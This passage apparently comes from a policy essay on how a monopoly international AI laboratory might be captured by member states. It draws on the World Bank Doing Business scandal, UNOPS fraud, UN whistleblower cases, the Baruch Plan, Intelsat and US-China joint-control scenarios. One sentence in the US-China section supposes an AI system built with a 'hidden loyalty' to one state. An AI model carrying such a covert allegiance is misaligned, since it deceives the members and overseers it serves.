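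One idea was to include data from Hong Kong. The report alleged that when this failed, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved. According to Niepelt's summary, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff changed China's scores for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China ranked 78th, the same as the year before.

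Staff also altered data in the 2020 edition. One set of changes let Saudi Arabia overtake Jordan as the most improved economy. The World Bank (2020) later corrected the figures. Saudi Arabia fell one place to 63rd, the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th, and Azerbaijan, whose ranking the alterations had lowered, rose from 34th to 28th.

Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned the integrity of the *Doing Business* rankings in January 2018 and left his post soon afterwards. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says the affair proved him right about how easily the rankings could be manipulated. But staff did not report the altered data internally until June 2020, almost three years after the change to China's ranking. Machen and colleagues found that staff had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. After the report, the Bank paused the rankings and began an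 internal audit, and the board's ethics committee then brought in Machen's team of lawyers. The Bank published the lawyers' findings in September 2021 and ended *Doing Business* the same day.

By then Georgieva was head of the IMF. She said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" of the report and had only asked staff to check the data. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the ranking in 2017, said publicly that Georgieva never pressured him and that the lawyers had left out much of what he told them. The case against her rested largely on what staff remembered of meetings and on her thanking people afterwards, not on a written order to change a score.

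The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. On 11 October 2021 it announced that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and that it had full confidence in her. France, Germany, Italy and Britain had supported her. The United States was more doubtful but accepted that it had no basis for removing her without more direct evidence.

That is a reasonable standard for dismissing someone, but the IMF's board did not investigate the facts itself, and European governments had a stake in the post, which they fill by custom. The board gave her a second term in 2024.

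The change to China's ranking meets the definition of capture, whatever Georgieva's part in it, because it served one member, broke the World Bank's data rules and misled everybody who relied on the ranking. The lawyers did not show that China had asked for a particular number. As with the Bank's politically driven lending, staff may have known what a powerful member wanted without being told.

### The UNOPS investments

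The leaders of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) escaped control with no powerful state involved. UNOPS builds roads, clinics and other projects for governments and UN agencies. It is funded by the fees it charges them, so member states could not restrain it by withholding dues. By 2020 it had built up reserves far larger than it needed.

The head of UNOPS, Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian justice minister, and her deputy, Vitaly Vanshelboim, decided to invest some of this money in housing and energy projects. Vanshelboim was credited with saving UNOPS from bankruptcy in 2007. Tens of millions of dollars went to companies controlled by a single family, the Kendricks, and the scheme largely bypassed the usual safeguards, according to an audit by KPMG's Finnish office described in Devex's *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge*.

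The UN Board of Auditors had noted that UNOPS was relying heavily on one partner. Staff had doubts too. The UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears staff cases, found that Vanshelboim played down others' concerns, hid relevant information and exaggerated the urgency to get quick approval. UNOPS's internal investigators reported to Faremo, so staff who distrusted her office had little reason to go to them. A review after the scandal found that many people had been afraid to speak up.

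UN investigators were already looking into the scheme when press reports made the losses public in 2022. Faremo resigned that May, and the UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023. In *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the UN Dispute Tribunal held him responsible for a loss of $58.8 million and upheld his dismissal and a fine of a year's salary. According to ABC News' *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*, the judges said he had "committed fraud against the organization" and had received financial benefits from undisclosed dealings with Kendrick.

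An order to repay does not guarantee that the money will be recovered. In its reply to the auditors' July 2025 recommendations, UNOPS said it did not expect to complete the three on recovering the lost funds until 2027.

### Retaliation against whistleblowers

The UN has had a policy against retaliation since 2005 and strengthened it in 2017. Staff can ask the UN's Ethics Office for protection and can challenge a dismissal before the Dispute Tribunal. In 2018 the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the whole UN system, surveyed staff and found that many still did not report misconduct, partly because they feared retaliation.

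A manager who had handled the UN pension fund's bonds since 2008 criticized policies that he and his colleagues thought would lose large sums, and the UN ended his employment. In 2025 a UN tribunal ruled in his favour and said that the group "had a duty to agitate" against those policies, according to *UN tribunal acts on wrongful firing* (2025), a blog post that quotes the judgment. He had asked for two reviews by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) as evidence. OIOS had completed them, but the UN administration controlled who could see them and withheld them even after the tribunal ordered it to produce them.

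In 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish official at the UN human rights office, gave French authorities an internal report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. His superiors suspended him, and OIOS, the UN's internal watchdog, investigated him for the leak. A tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension. An independent panel later concluded that the head of OIOS had abused her authority by opening the investigation without making sure there was enough evidence.

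Emma Reilly, a lawyer in the same office, alleged that from 2013 it had given Chinese diplomats the names of activists who planned to attend meetings of the Human Rights Council. The UN said that it had only confirmed some names, had stopped in 2015, and had caused nobody harm. It dismissed her in 2021 for disclosing information without permission. The two sides still disagree about how long the practice lasted, but the UN's own account confirms that the office helped a powerful member without the activists' consent.

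These are the cases that became public, so they can't be used to estimate how often the UN retaliates. But they show that a ruling in the employee's favour may come years later, after their career has ended.

### When a watchdog can restrain an organization

A watchdog's success depends most on whether the board is willing to act. The CAO had its own staff, a public complaints process and the power to open cases, but the board still overrode it within months of receiving its report. By contrast, when the Panel criticized the Chinese resettlement project, influential board members already agreed with the Panel.

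When a board won't act on a watchdog's findings, the best substitute is the watchdog's right to publish them. The Cambodia report became public along with management's reply, so everyone could see what the board had rejected, and more than 100 organizations and experts protested, according to TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). A board that controls publication can avoid such public scrutiny. ICIJ reported that the IFC's board had held back a damning CAO report on a Liberian rubber company for over a year.

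A watchdog can more easily reach an unwelcome conclusion if it is appointed independently and has a secure budget. The budget is harder to protect, because an office that bills the departments it audits can lose work by being strict, and member states can let a unit lapse when it starts to catch their own nationals.

Outside complainants raise cases that insiders would rather ignore. Villagers don't need the World Bank's files to know that a dam has flooded their fields. A monopoly laboratory might have no such complainants. If it secretly gave one government better access to its systems, the other members might never notice, so its watchdog would have to find the evidence itself or rely on employees willing to risk their careers.

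## The Baruch Plan and Intelsat as earlier designs for an international monopoly

Governments must agree to create an organization before tribunals and watchdogs can do anything, and a monopoly requires more of its members than any organization described so far. The United States has proposed an international monopoly twice. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under a single international authority, but the Soviet Union refused to join. Intelsat, which began in 1964, ran the world's communications satellites. The United States dominated it for years, then gave up much of its power in talks that the founding agreements required.

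### What Baruch proposed

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had atomic bombs. A board of American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drew up a plan for international ownership. The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, added penalties and presented the result to the commission on 14 June.

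In his 1946 speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch called for an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and license safer work such as research reactors. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

Baruch argued that a monopoly would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could run nuclear plants, any other plant would be proof of a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what each government's plants were for. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in nuclear knowledge, because inspectors could not recognize the misuse of methods they did not understand. The Authority would therefore have both developed nuclear technology and policed its use, as MAGIC would with advanced AI.

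The plan had some protection against host states. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world. But he left the Authority's powers and limits to a later charter, and did not say how members would vote or who would choose its head.

Baruch was much more definite about punishment, and insisted that no Security Council veto should protect a country that broke the nuclear treaty. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

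### The Soviet objections

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. One committee would then work on sharing scientific information and another on ways to ensure compliance.

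The Dutch delegate answered that governments had broken earlier bans on weapons, including one on poisoning wells, as Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal* records. Gromyko was not persuaded, and in July he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

His most telling objection was about who would control the Authority. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Authority would contain "a majority on whose benevolent attitude" the Soviet Union could not count, and that no country could hand over the fate of its economy to it, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). Many people then expected atomic power to become a major source of energy, so an Authority that decided where to build plants could have held back Soviet industry without breaking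 any rule.

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none. Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted with the United States, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

Gromyko also objected that the United States would keep its bombs, and go on making them, until the control system was complete. He accused it of using this production to put political pressure on other countries, according to the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). The United States answered that it had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, a scientist who advised on the plan, argued that if the United States gave up its bombs in one step, the Soviet Union would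 have the stronger forces.

That was a reasonable fear, but the American solution shifted the risk to the Soviet Union. The consultants' report assured American readers that if the system collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have the advantage, because all the working plants would be on its soil. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have opened its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors. The plan also set no date for eliminating the last American bomb. The commission would decide when each stage was complete, and ten of its twelve members had just voted with the United States.

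### Whether other terms could have worked

The ban on vetoes would have been the easiest part of the plan to drop. It offended the Soviet Union and added little, since punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant war whatever the Security Council decided. The commission noted in its report that a serious violation might give other states the right to defend themselves, and no veto could take that right away. A government that expected to be outvoted also had an honest reason to want a veto, although Baruch said that only would-be violators wanted one.

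A timetable for destroying the American bombs would have answered a more serious complaint. Bush wanted the plan's stages to be clear enough to reassure other countries, though he thought the negotiator should decide the details. The consultants had wanted to leave the stages out, because they feared that discussing them would signal distrust of the Soviet Union and make the plan look American. They eventually added a deliberately vague section on them.

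A weaker Authority, with powers to inspect but not to own, might also have been more acceptable. The Soviet position moved slightly in that direction. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko then accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, which narrowed the veto dispute to whether the veto should apply to punishment.

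The two sides were still far apart on inspection. Wu found that the Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants but not inspectors permanently stationed in a country, and that it offered almost no way to find secret plants. Inspectors with only those powers would have missed the kind of hidden programme that Iraq later ran.

Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. This is the best, though not conclusive, evidence that no wording would have saved the plan. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on the American one, and neither government made an offer that would have tested the other.

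The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the IAEA's inspections. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support. Both conclusions fit the 1946 vote, in which ten governments supported the plan but the Soviet Union, whose participation it needed, did not.

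### How Intelsat began

The United States was in a much stronger position on communications satellites. In the early 1960s it had a large technical lead and wanted a worldwide system that would carry American influence to developing countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company owned half by telephone companies and half by the public. The President appointed three of its 15 directors.

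Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, is the source for most of what follows. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realized they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The governments signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act.

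Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted some long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with about 61% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17%, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Hadshar and MacAskill give the initial American share as 60.1%, but that does not fit their other figures. If new members had received the full 17%, a share of 60.1% would have shrunk to 49.9%, while 61% would have shrunk to 50.6%.

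Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, rather than just a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European member. If members still disagreed after 60 days about satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The United States could then outvote all of Europe with those three allies. Members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict the result of a vote.

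Comsat, the company with the largest stake, also managed the system day to day and hired the firms that built the satellites. It had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. Members were supposed to receive contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched the best price and quality. This condition helped American manufacturers while they were ahead.

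### What the United States did with its position

The United States' most valuable gain was the choice of technology. The telephone company AT&T had planned satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served Europe and North America. American officials preferred satellites that orbit much higher and stay above the same point on the equator. These needed simpler ground stations, which made it easier to reach poor countries and suited the American military. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

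The United States also controlled the rockets. A 1965 presidential memorandum banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and the White House reissued it in 1967. Western Europe had no suitable rocket until Ariane in 1979, so a European government that disliked Intelsat's terms could not easily set up a separate satellite system. The ban did not last, and in 1974 France and Germany launched Symphonie, a regional satellite, on an American rocket.

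Little of this was capture, because the other members had agreed to the American majority, to Comsat's role and to a single global system. The launch ban protected that system as well as the American position in it. Using American rockets to extract favours that the agreements did not provide for would have been capture. Hadshar and MacAskill report no such case, though they are arguing for the model and do not set out to find abuses.

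The other members benefited from the arrangement. They got satellite links years before they could have built their own, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own the ground stations in their countries. Rules against charging some countries more than others later kept prices low for developing countries, where there was little competition.

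### The renegotiation of 1969–71

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The interim agreements required the United States to call a conference to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreements had to be open to all members of the UN's telecommunications agency and give every party a say in setting policy. Everyone expected the Europeans to be in a stronger position by then. The American negotiators knew they were trading later influence for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

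Intelsat's governing committee reported on the options in December 1968, and the first conference opened in Washington the following February. A second conference in 1970 also ended without agreement, but Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. Delegates finished the text in May 1971 at a final conference, where changes to the parts still in dispute needed a two-thirds majority. The agreements took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed.

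| | Interim terms of 1964 | Permanent terms of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61%, never less than half | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

The members also gained an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States wanted to keep the ban on regional systems but failed. Still, Comsat managed the satellites for about 15 years, and the old terms stayed in force during the talks, so the United States lost nothing from the delay.

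### Whether an AI laboratory could repeat it

Hadshar and MacAskill present Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build AGI. They think the United States would join only a project it led, and that allies might accept this in return for a real say in important decisions. They do not claim that such a project would be a good idea, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought has since drafted a treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat.

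Intelsat's history appeals to states worried about capture mainly because members could accept American dominance at first and reduce it later. The Europeans did this without a rival system, since Ariane first flew eight years after they had agreed the new terms. They had a written promise and the prospect of catching up. Intelsat gave them technical data, their engineers could learn to build satellites, and separate national systems were appearing by the 1970s.

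It also helped that the United States was giving up little. It had already chosen the type of satellite, which was the decision it cared about most, and its armed forces had their own satellites. It also wanted the goodwill of the countries Intelsat served, which a fight to keep control would have damaged. Losing management of a telephone network did not threaten American security, but a state that lost control of the most advanced AI might feel that its security was threatened.

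The partners in an AI monopoly would find it harder to catch up. They would have promised not to build advanced AI systems themselves, and under the secrecy that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, most would learn little about how the laboratory built them. Some of their scientists would work at the laboratory but could not use that experience at home. If AI speeds up AI research, the state with the best access could pull further ahead each year. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

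The partners might start with more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964, because the United States still depends on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that this leverage could disappear if the United States built up its own industry, or once it had enough chips. The partners' position would then weaken over time, whereas the Europeans' position in Intelsat grew stronger. A promise to renegotiate in five years would therefore be worth much less to the partners than a good voting rule from the start.

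A renegotiation date would be more useful if the old terms expired on that date. Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force during renegotiation, so the side that benefited from them could wait without harm. An AI treaty could instead bar the laboratory from training any larger system after the deadline until members had agreed on new terms. Delay would then hurt every member, including the dominant one. But AI would need a much earlier date than satellites did, because a lead of months may matter and 15 years of management by one state's company might leave nothing to renegotiate.

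Even a successful renegotiation might not undo what happened before it. When Comsat stopped managing Intelsat, the satellites stayed with the organization, and Comsat could not keep a copy of them. A company that had run an AI laboratory, however, could keep a copy of the model weights, and it would still have the system even if the other members cut its votes to 40%, or to nothing. Intelsat's example is therefore most useful for powers that a member can hand back, such as votes, budgets and appointments.

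Intelsat is also a poor guide to dealing with rivals. Every founding member was an American ally or friend. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but that system remained small and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade. A competitor would matter more to an AI monopoly. Hadshar and MacAskill think that a project limited to a few close allies, perhaps only the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be easier to agree on, but acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. If China stayed outside and kept developing its own AI, the laboratory would have a monopoly only among its own members.

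## A laboratory controlled jointly by the United States and China

Under the Intelsat model, one state is in charge and the others have to trust it. China could instead join as an equal. The United States and China would each appoint half of the governing board, and the laboratory could do nothing important unless both agreed.

### The case for two equal controllers

At UNSCOM the United States could keep intercepts to itself because no other member could check what the NSA had collected. China would be much harder to deceive. Its engineers might recognize a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and its intelligence service would watch every American on the staff, just as the United States could watch the Chinese staff. A threat to leave would lose some of its force because the other side could make it too. Neither country would have to fear being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The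 laboratory would also bring together the two countries most likely to race each other.

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain. British crews ran the missiles, American officers controlled the warheads, and a launch needed a key from each. Requiring two keys suits a missile because the right decision on almost every day is not to launch it. A laboratory run by the United States and China would have to make decisions constantly, and the two countries, unlike Britain and the United States, are not close allies.

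### What the two governments have agreed so far

Published plans for a monopoly laboratory do not give the United States and China equal control. Hausenloy and colleagues would admit both countries to MAGIC but give them no special status. Hadshar and MacAskill see advantages in including China but expect the United States to insist on leading. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Two states can restrain themselves without building anything together, so this argument supports a joint halt at least as much as a joint laboratory.

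So far, the United States and China have held talks on AI. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

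The channel is still mostly a promise. In mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff it, which incidents it covered or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also use different names for the dialogue. Washington says "super intelligence" and claims that both leaders chose the term, while China's foreign ministry says "AI". Similarly, Liu (2026) observed in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that after the May summit both sides claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

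Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI systems (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. That week the United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

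The dialogue and the channel both fall short of a joint laboratory, and both governments' stated positions point away from one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and a laboratory run by two states would fit poorly with that aim.

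### How two vetoes produce both collusion and deadlock

Suppose the joint laboratory has three proposals before it:

- Option A gives its best system to the American and Chinese governments and nobody else.
- Option B gives every country a tool that repairs security flaws in software. American companies wrote most of the software and gain the most, while Chinese spies lose some of their ways in.
- Option C gives every country a tool for designing cheaper batteries. Chinese manufacturers gain the most, and their American competitors lose.

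The numbers below are invented. They show how much better or worse off each party would be than if the laboratory did nothing.

| Option | United States | China | Everyone else | Total | Result with two vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | −10 | −2 | Passes |
| B | +3 | −1 | +10 | +12 | China blocks it |
| C | −1 | +3 | +10 | +12 | The United States blocks it |

Only proposal A passes, and it is the one that leaves the world worse off. Passing A is collusion, because the two controllers gain at the expense of states with no vote. Blocking B and C is deadlock. Both outcomes result from the same rule, under which a proposal passes if the United States and China each gain and fails otherwise.

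The two countries could break the deadlock by trading votes. If they passed B and C together, each would gain 2 and everyone else would gain 20. But the battery tool might not be ready until a year after the security tool, and China would have to trust the United States to vote for it then.

Rivalry makes trading harder. Suppose each country counts half of the other's gain as a loss to itself. A proposal worth +3 to the United States and +1 to China would then fail, because China would score it as 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Option A, worth +4 to each, would still pass, because each would score it as 4 − 2 = +2. So the more the two countries worry about falling behind each other, the more they will favour deals that benefit them equally. An easy way to get equal benefits is at the expense of the states without a vote.

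Whether option A would be capture depends on the treaty. If the other members had ratified a treaty that gave the United States and China a veto each and imposed no duty to share, the two countries would only be using their formal influence. If the treaty required the laboratory to serve all its members, they would be doing jointly what the definition of capture describes a single state doing.

### Deadlock in occupied Germany

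After Germany surrendered in 1945, the American, British, French and Soviet commanders governed it through the Allied Control Council in Berlin. Each commander ruled his own zone, and decisions about Germany as a whole had to be unanimous. The council had four members rather than two, but each had the kind of veto that the United States and China would have in a joint laboratory.

The Council achieved a good deal where the victors agreed. It repealed Nazi laws, set rules for war crimes trials and, in February 1947, formally abolished Prussia. It did much worse on the economy. France caused the first serious trouble. The other three had agreed at Potsdam, without inviting France, to create central German departments for matters such as transport and finance. France feared a strong Germany and blocked the departments in autumn 1945.

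The dispute over money is the closest parallel to an AI laboratory. All four powers accepted that Germany needed a new currency, but they could not agree on where to print it. The Soviet Union wanted to print part of it in Leipzig, in its zone. The United States refused, because in 1944 it had given the Soviet Union duplicate plates for the occupation currency, and Soviet authorities had then printed enormous amounts without telling anyone how much. A set of plates is rather like a copy of model weights, because whoever holds one can use it without the other owners seeing how much. By late 1947, while the talks continued, the United States was secretly printing new notes.

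The Soviet commander, Vasily Sokolovsky, walked out on 20 March 1948, after the Western powers had discussed a West German state without him. In June they introduced their new currency, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

The voting rule determined what happened when the Council's members disagreed, although it did not cause the Cold War and a different rule would probably not have kept the Council together. Because each commander could act alone in his own zone, deadlock led to two German economies and then two German states. If each government could likewise act alone in its own part of a joint laboratory, deadlock would turn the laboratory into two national programmes.

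One piece of the arrangement survived, the four-power air safety centre in Berlin, where Soviet officers kept working beside Western ones through the blockade and until 1990. All four powers wanted to prevent collisions, and the centre had to settle little else. This is mildly encouraging for the incident channel, which also has a narrow task that both sides need done.

### The nuclear treaty that two rivals drafted

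In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to an 18-nation disarmament committee that they co-chaired in Geneva. Their draft would stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but did not require either of them to give up any. The final treaty lets any of the five recognized nuclear powers block an amendment. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986. India has always refused to join the treaty and calls it discriminatory. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described the system around it as superpower collusion.

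Others see the treaty as a good bargain for most of its members. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, had been asking for such an agreement since 1958. A country without a bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

The other states also changed the text to include a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a first term of 25 years instead of permanent duration. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

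On this evidence, the NPT was a milder form of collusion than option A. The superpowers wrote the rules to suit themselves, but most other states probably gained too. The superpowers had to offer something, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is of little use unless the countries that might build them sign it. The weakest part of the bargain was the promise to disarm, which had no deadline and no penalty.

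Most countries would have less to bargain with over AI than they did over nuclear weapons. The United States and China would need the consent of the few states that could build advanced AI themselves or that supply the chips. They could ignore the rest more easily than the superpowers could in 1968, when dozens of countries might have developed a nuclear bomb within a generation.

### Possible repairs and their costs

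Giving other states a share of the votes seems the obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on the majority required. Suppose that everyone else votes as a third bloc and that each bloc supports whatever benefits it:

| Who must agree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Any two of the three blocs | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| All three blocs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
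| The third bloc, plus the United States or China | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Only the last rule stops the bad proposal and allows both good ones, but it also lets the third bloc join one great power against the other. An option worth +6 to the United States, −8 to China and +1 to everyone else would pass, although it does more harm than good. China would then be in the position that the Soviet Union refused in 1946, and so would the United States if the third bloc sided with China. Either power might accept being outvoted on minor matters if it kept a veto over its security, but the two would then disagree about which matters were minor.

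The third bloc would also consist of about 190 governments with different interests. The two powers would compete for their votes with loans and threats, much as large IMF shareholders appear to have rewarded temporary members of the Security Council.

A neutral chair with a casting vote would let B and C through. The chair could not stop A, because there is no tie to break when the two powers agree. The two powers would also have to agree on a chair. The Security Council's failure to agree on a new Secretary-General in ten straw polls shows how a veto over appointments can paralyse an organization before it reaches any other decision.

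Arbitration has worked between enemies. In 1981 Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims left over from the Iranian revolution. Each country appoints three of the nine arbitrators, and those six choose three neutral ones. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses for them, so neither country can block the tribunal by refusing every name. Two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984, but the tribunal still finished more than 3,900 cases. Americans who won could collect their money because $1 billion of Iran's assets had been set aside in a Dutch bank.

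The tribunal decided who owed what for past events, and some of its cases lasted decades. Arbitrators could decide whether an engineer broke a joint laboratory's rules on access. They would be much less useful when one side thinks a training run is becoming dangerous and the other does not, because the laboratory would need an answer within days and the law does not provide one.

A default rule is quicker because it sets in advance what happens if the two countries disagree. World trade law changed its default in 1995. Before then, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. This worked until the United States began blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which still required consensus. The appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

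A joint laboratory needs a rule for whether work stops or continues when the United States and China disagree. If work stops, either country can halt a dangerous training run, but either can also freeze the laboratory to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. The country with the better secret programme at home would lose least from a freeze. If work continues, one country can keep a training run going while the other warns that it is unsafe.

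A treaty could use both defaults. If the two countries could not agree, new training runs would stop while security repairs and services that other countries rely on would continue. That would protect the public from most of the harm of a deadlock, but it would create disputes over whether a large update to an existing system is a repair or a new training run.

None of these defaults prevents collusion. To prevent it, the treaty would have to limit what the two powers may decide even when they agree. It could forbid them to keep a system to themselves, use it for military purposes or raise the limit on its size without the consent of other members. Such limits would be slow to change as the technology changed, and nobody could force the world's two strongest states to respect them. Other countries' best hope would be to control something the laboratory needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines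 or a data centre outside the United States and China.

### If one side leaves

Britain and the United States once shared control of the atomic bomb, at least on paper. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. But the bombs and the factories were in the United States. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, banned nearly all sharing of atomic secrets with other countries. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. British scientists who had worked on the American project took home much of what they had learned, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

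Even between close allies, joint control did not last once one of them held everything of value. Britain's scientists needed years to turn what they knew into a weapon, but a country that took the model weights when it left an AI laboratory could use them almost at once.

Where the weights are kept would therefore matter more than the exit clause. If they were all in the United States, China would have a veto much like Britain's. If each country had a full copy, the balance would be fairer, but either could leave at any time, and the race would start again from a more advanced level. Keeping the weights in a third country, or splitting them so that neither side has a working copy, would make leaving less attractive.

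A treaty could require a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to delete all its copies of the systems. The notice might be useful, but nobody can prove that a state has kept no copy. Both countries would also be more tempted to leave as the systems improved. Each would know that the other was tempted, and might leave early for fear that the other would leave first.

### Whether rivals would allow audits

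The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite their mutual suspicion. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors measured what left the factory and did not need to see the missile designs, but people auditing an AI laboratory would have to examine its code, training data and weights.

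That kind of access reveals weaknesses. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks partly for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say less. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information. Such information would not be enough for an audit.

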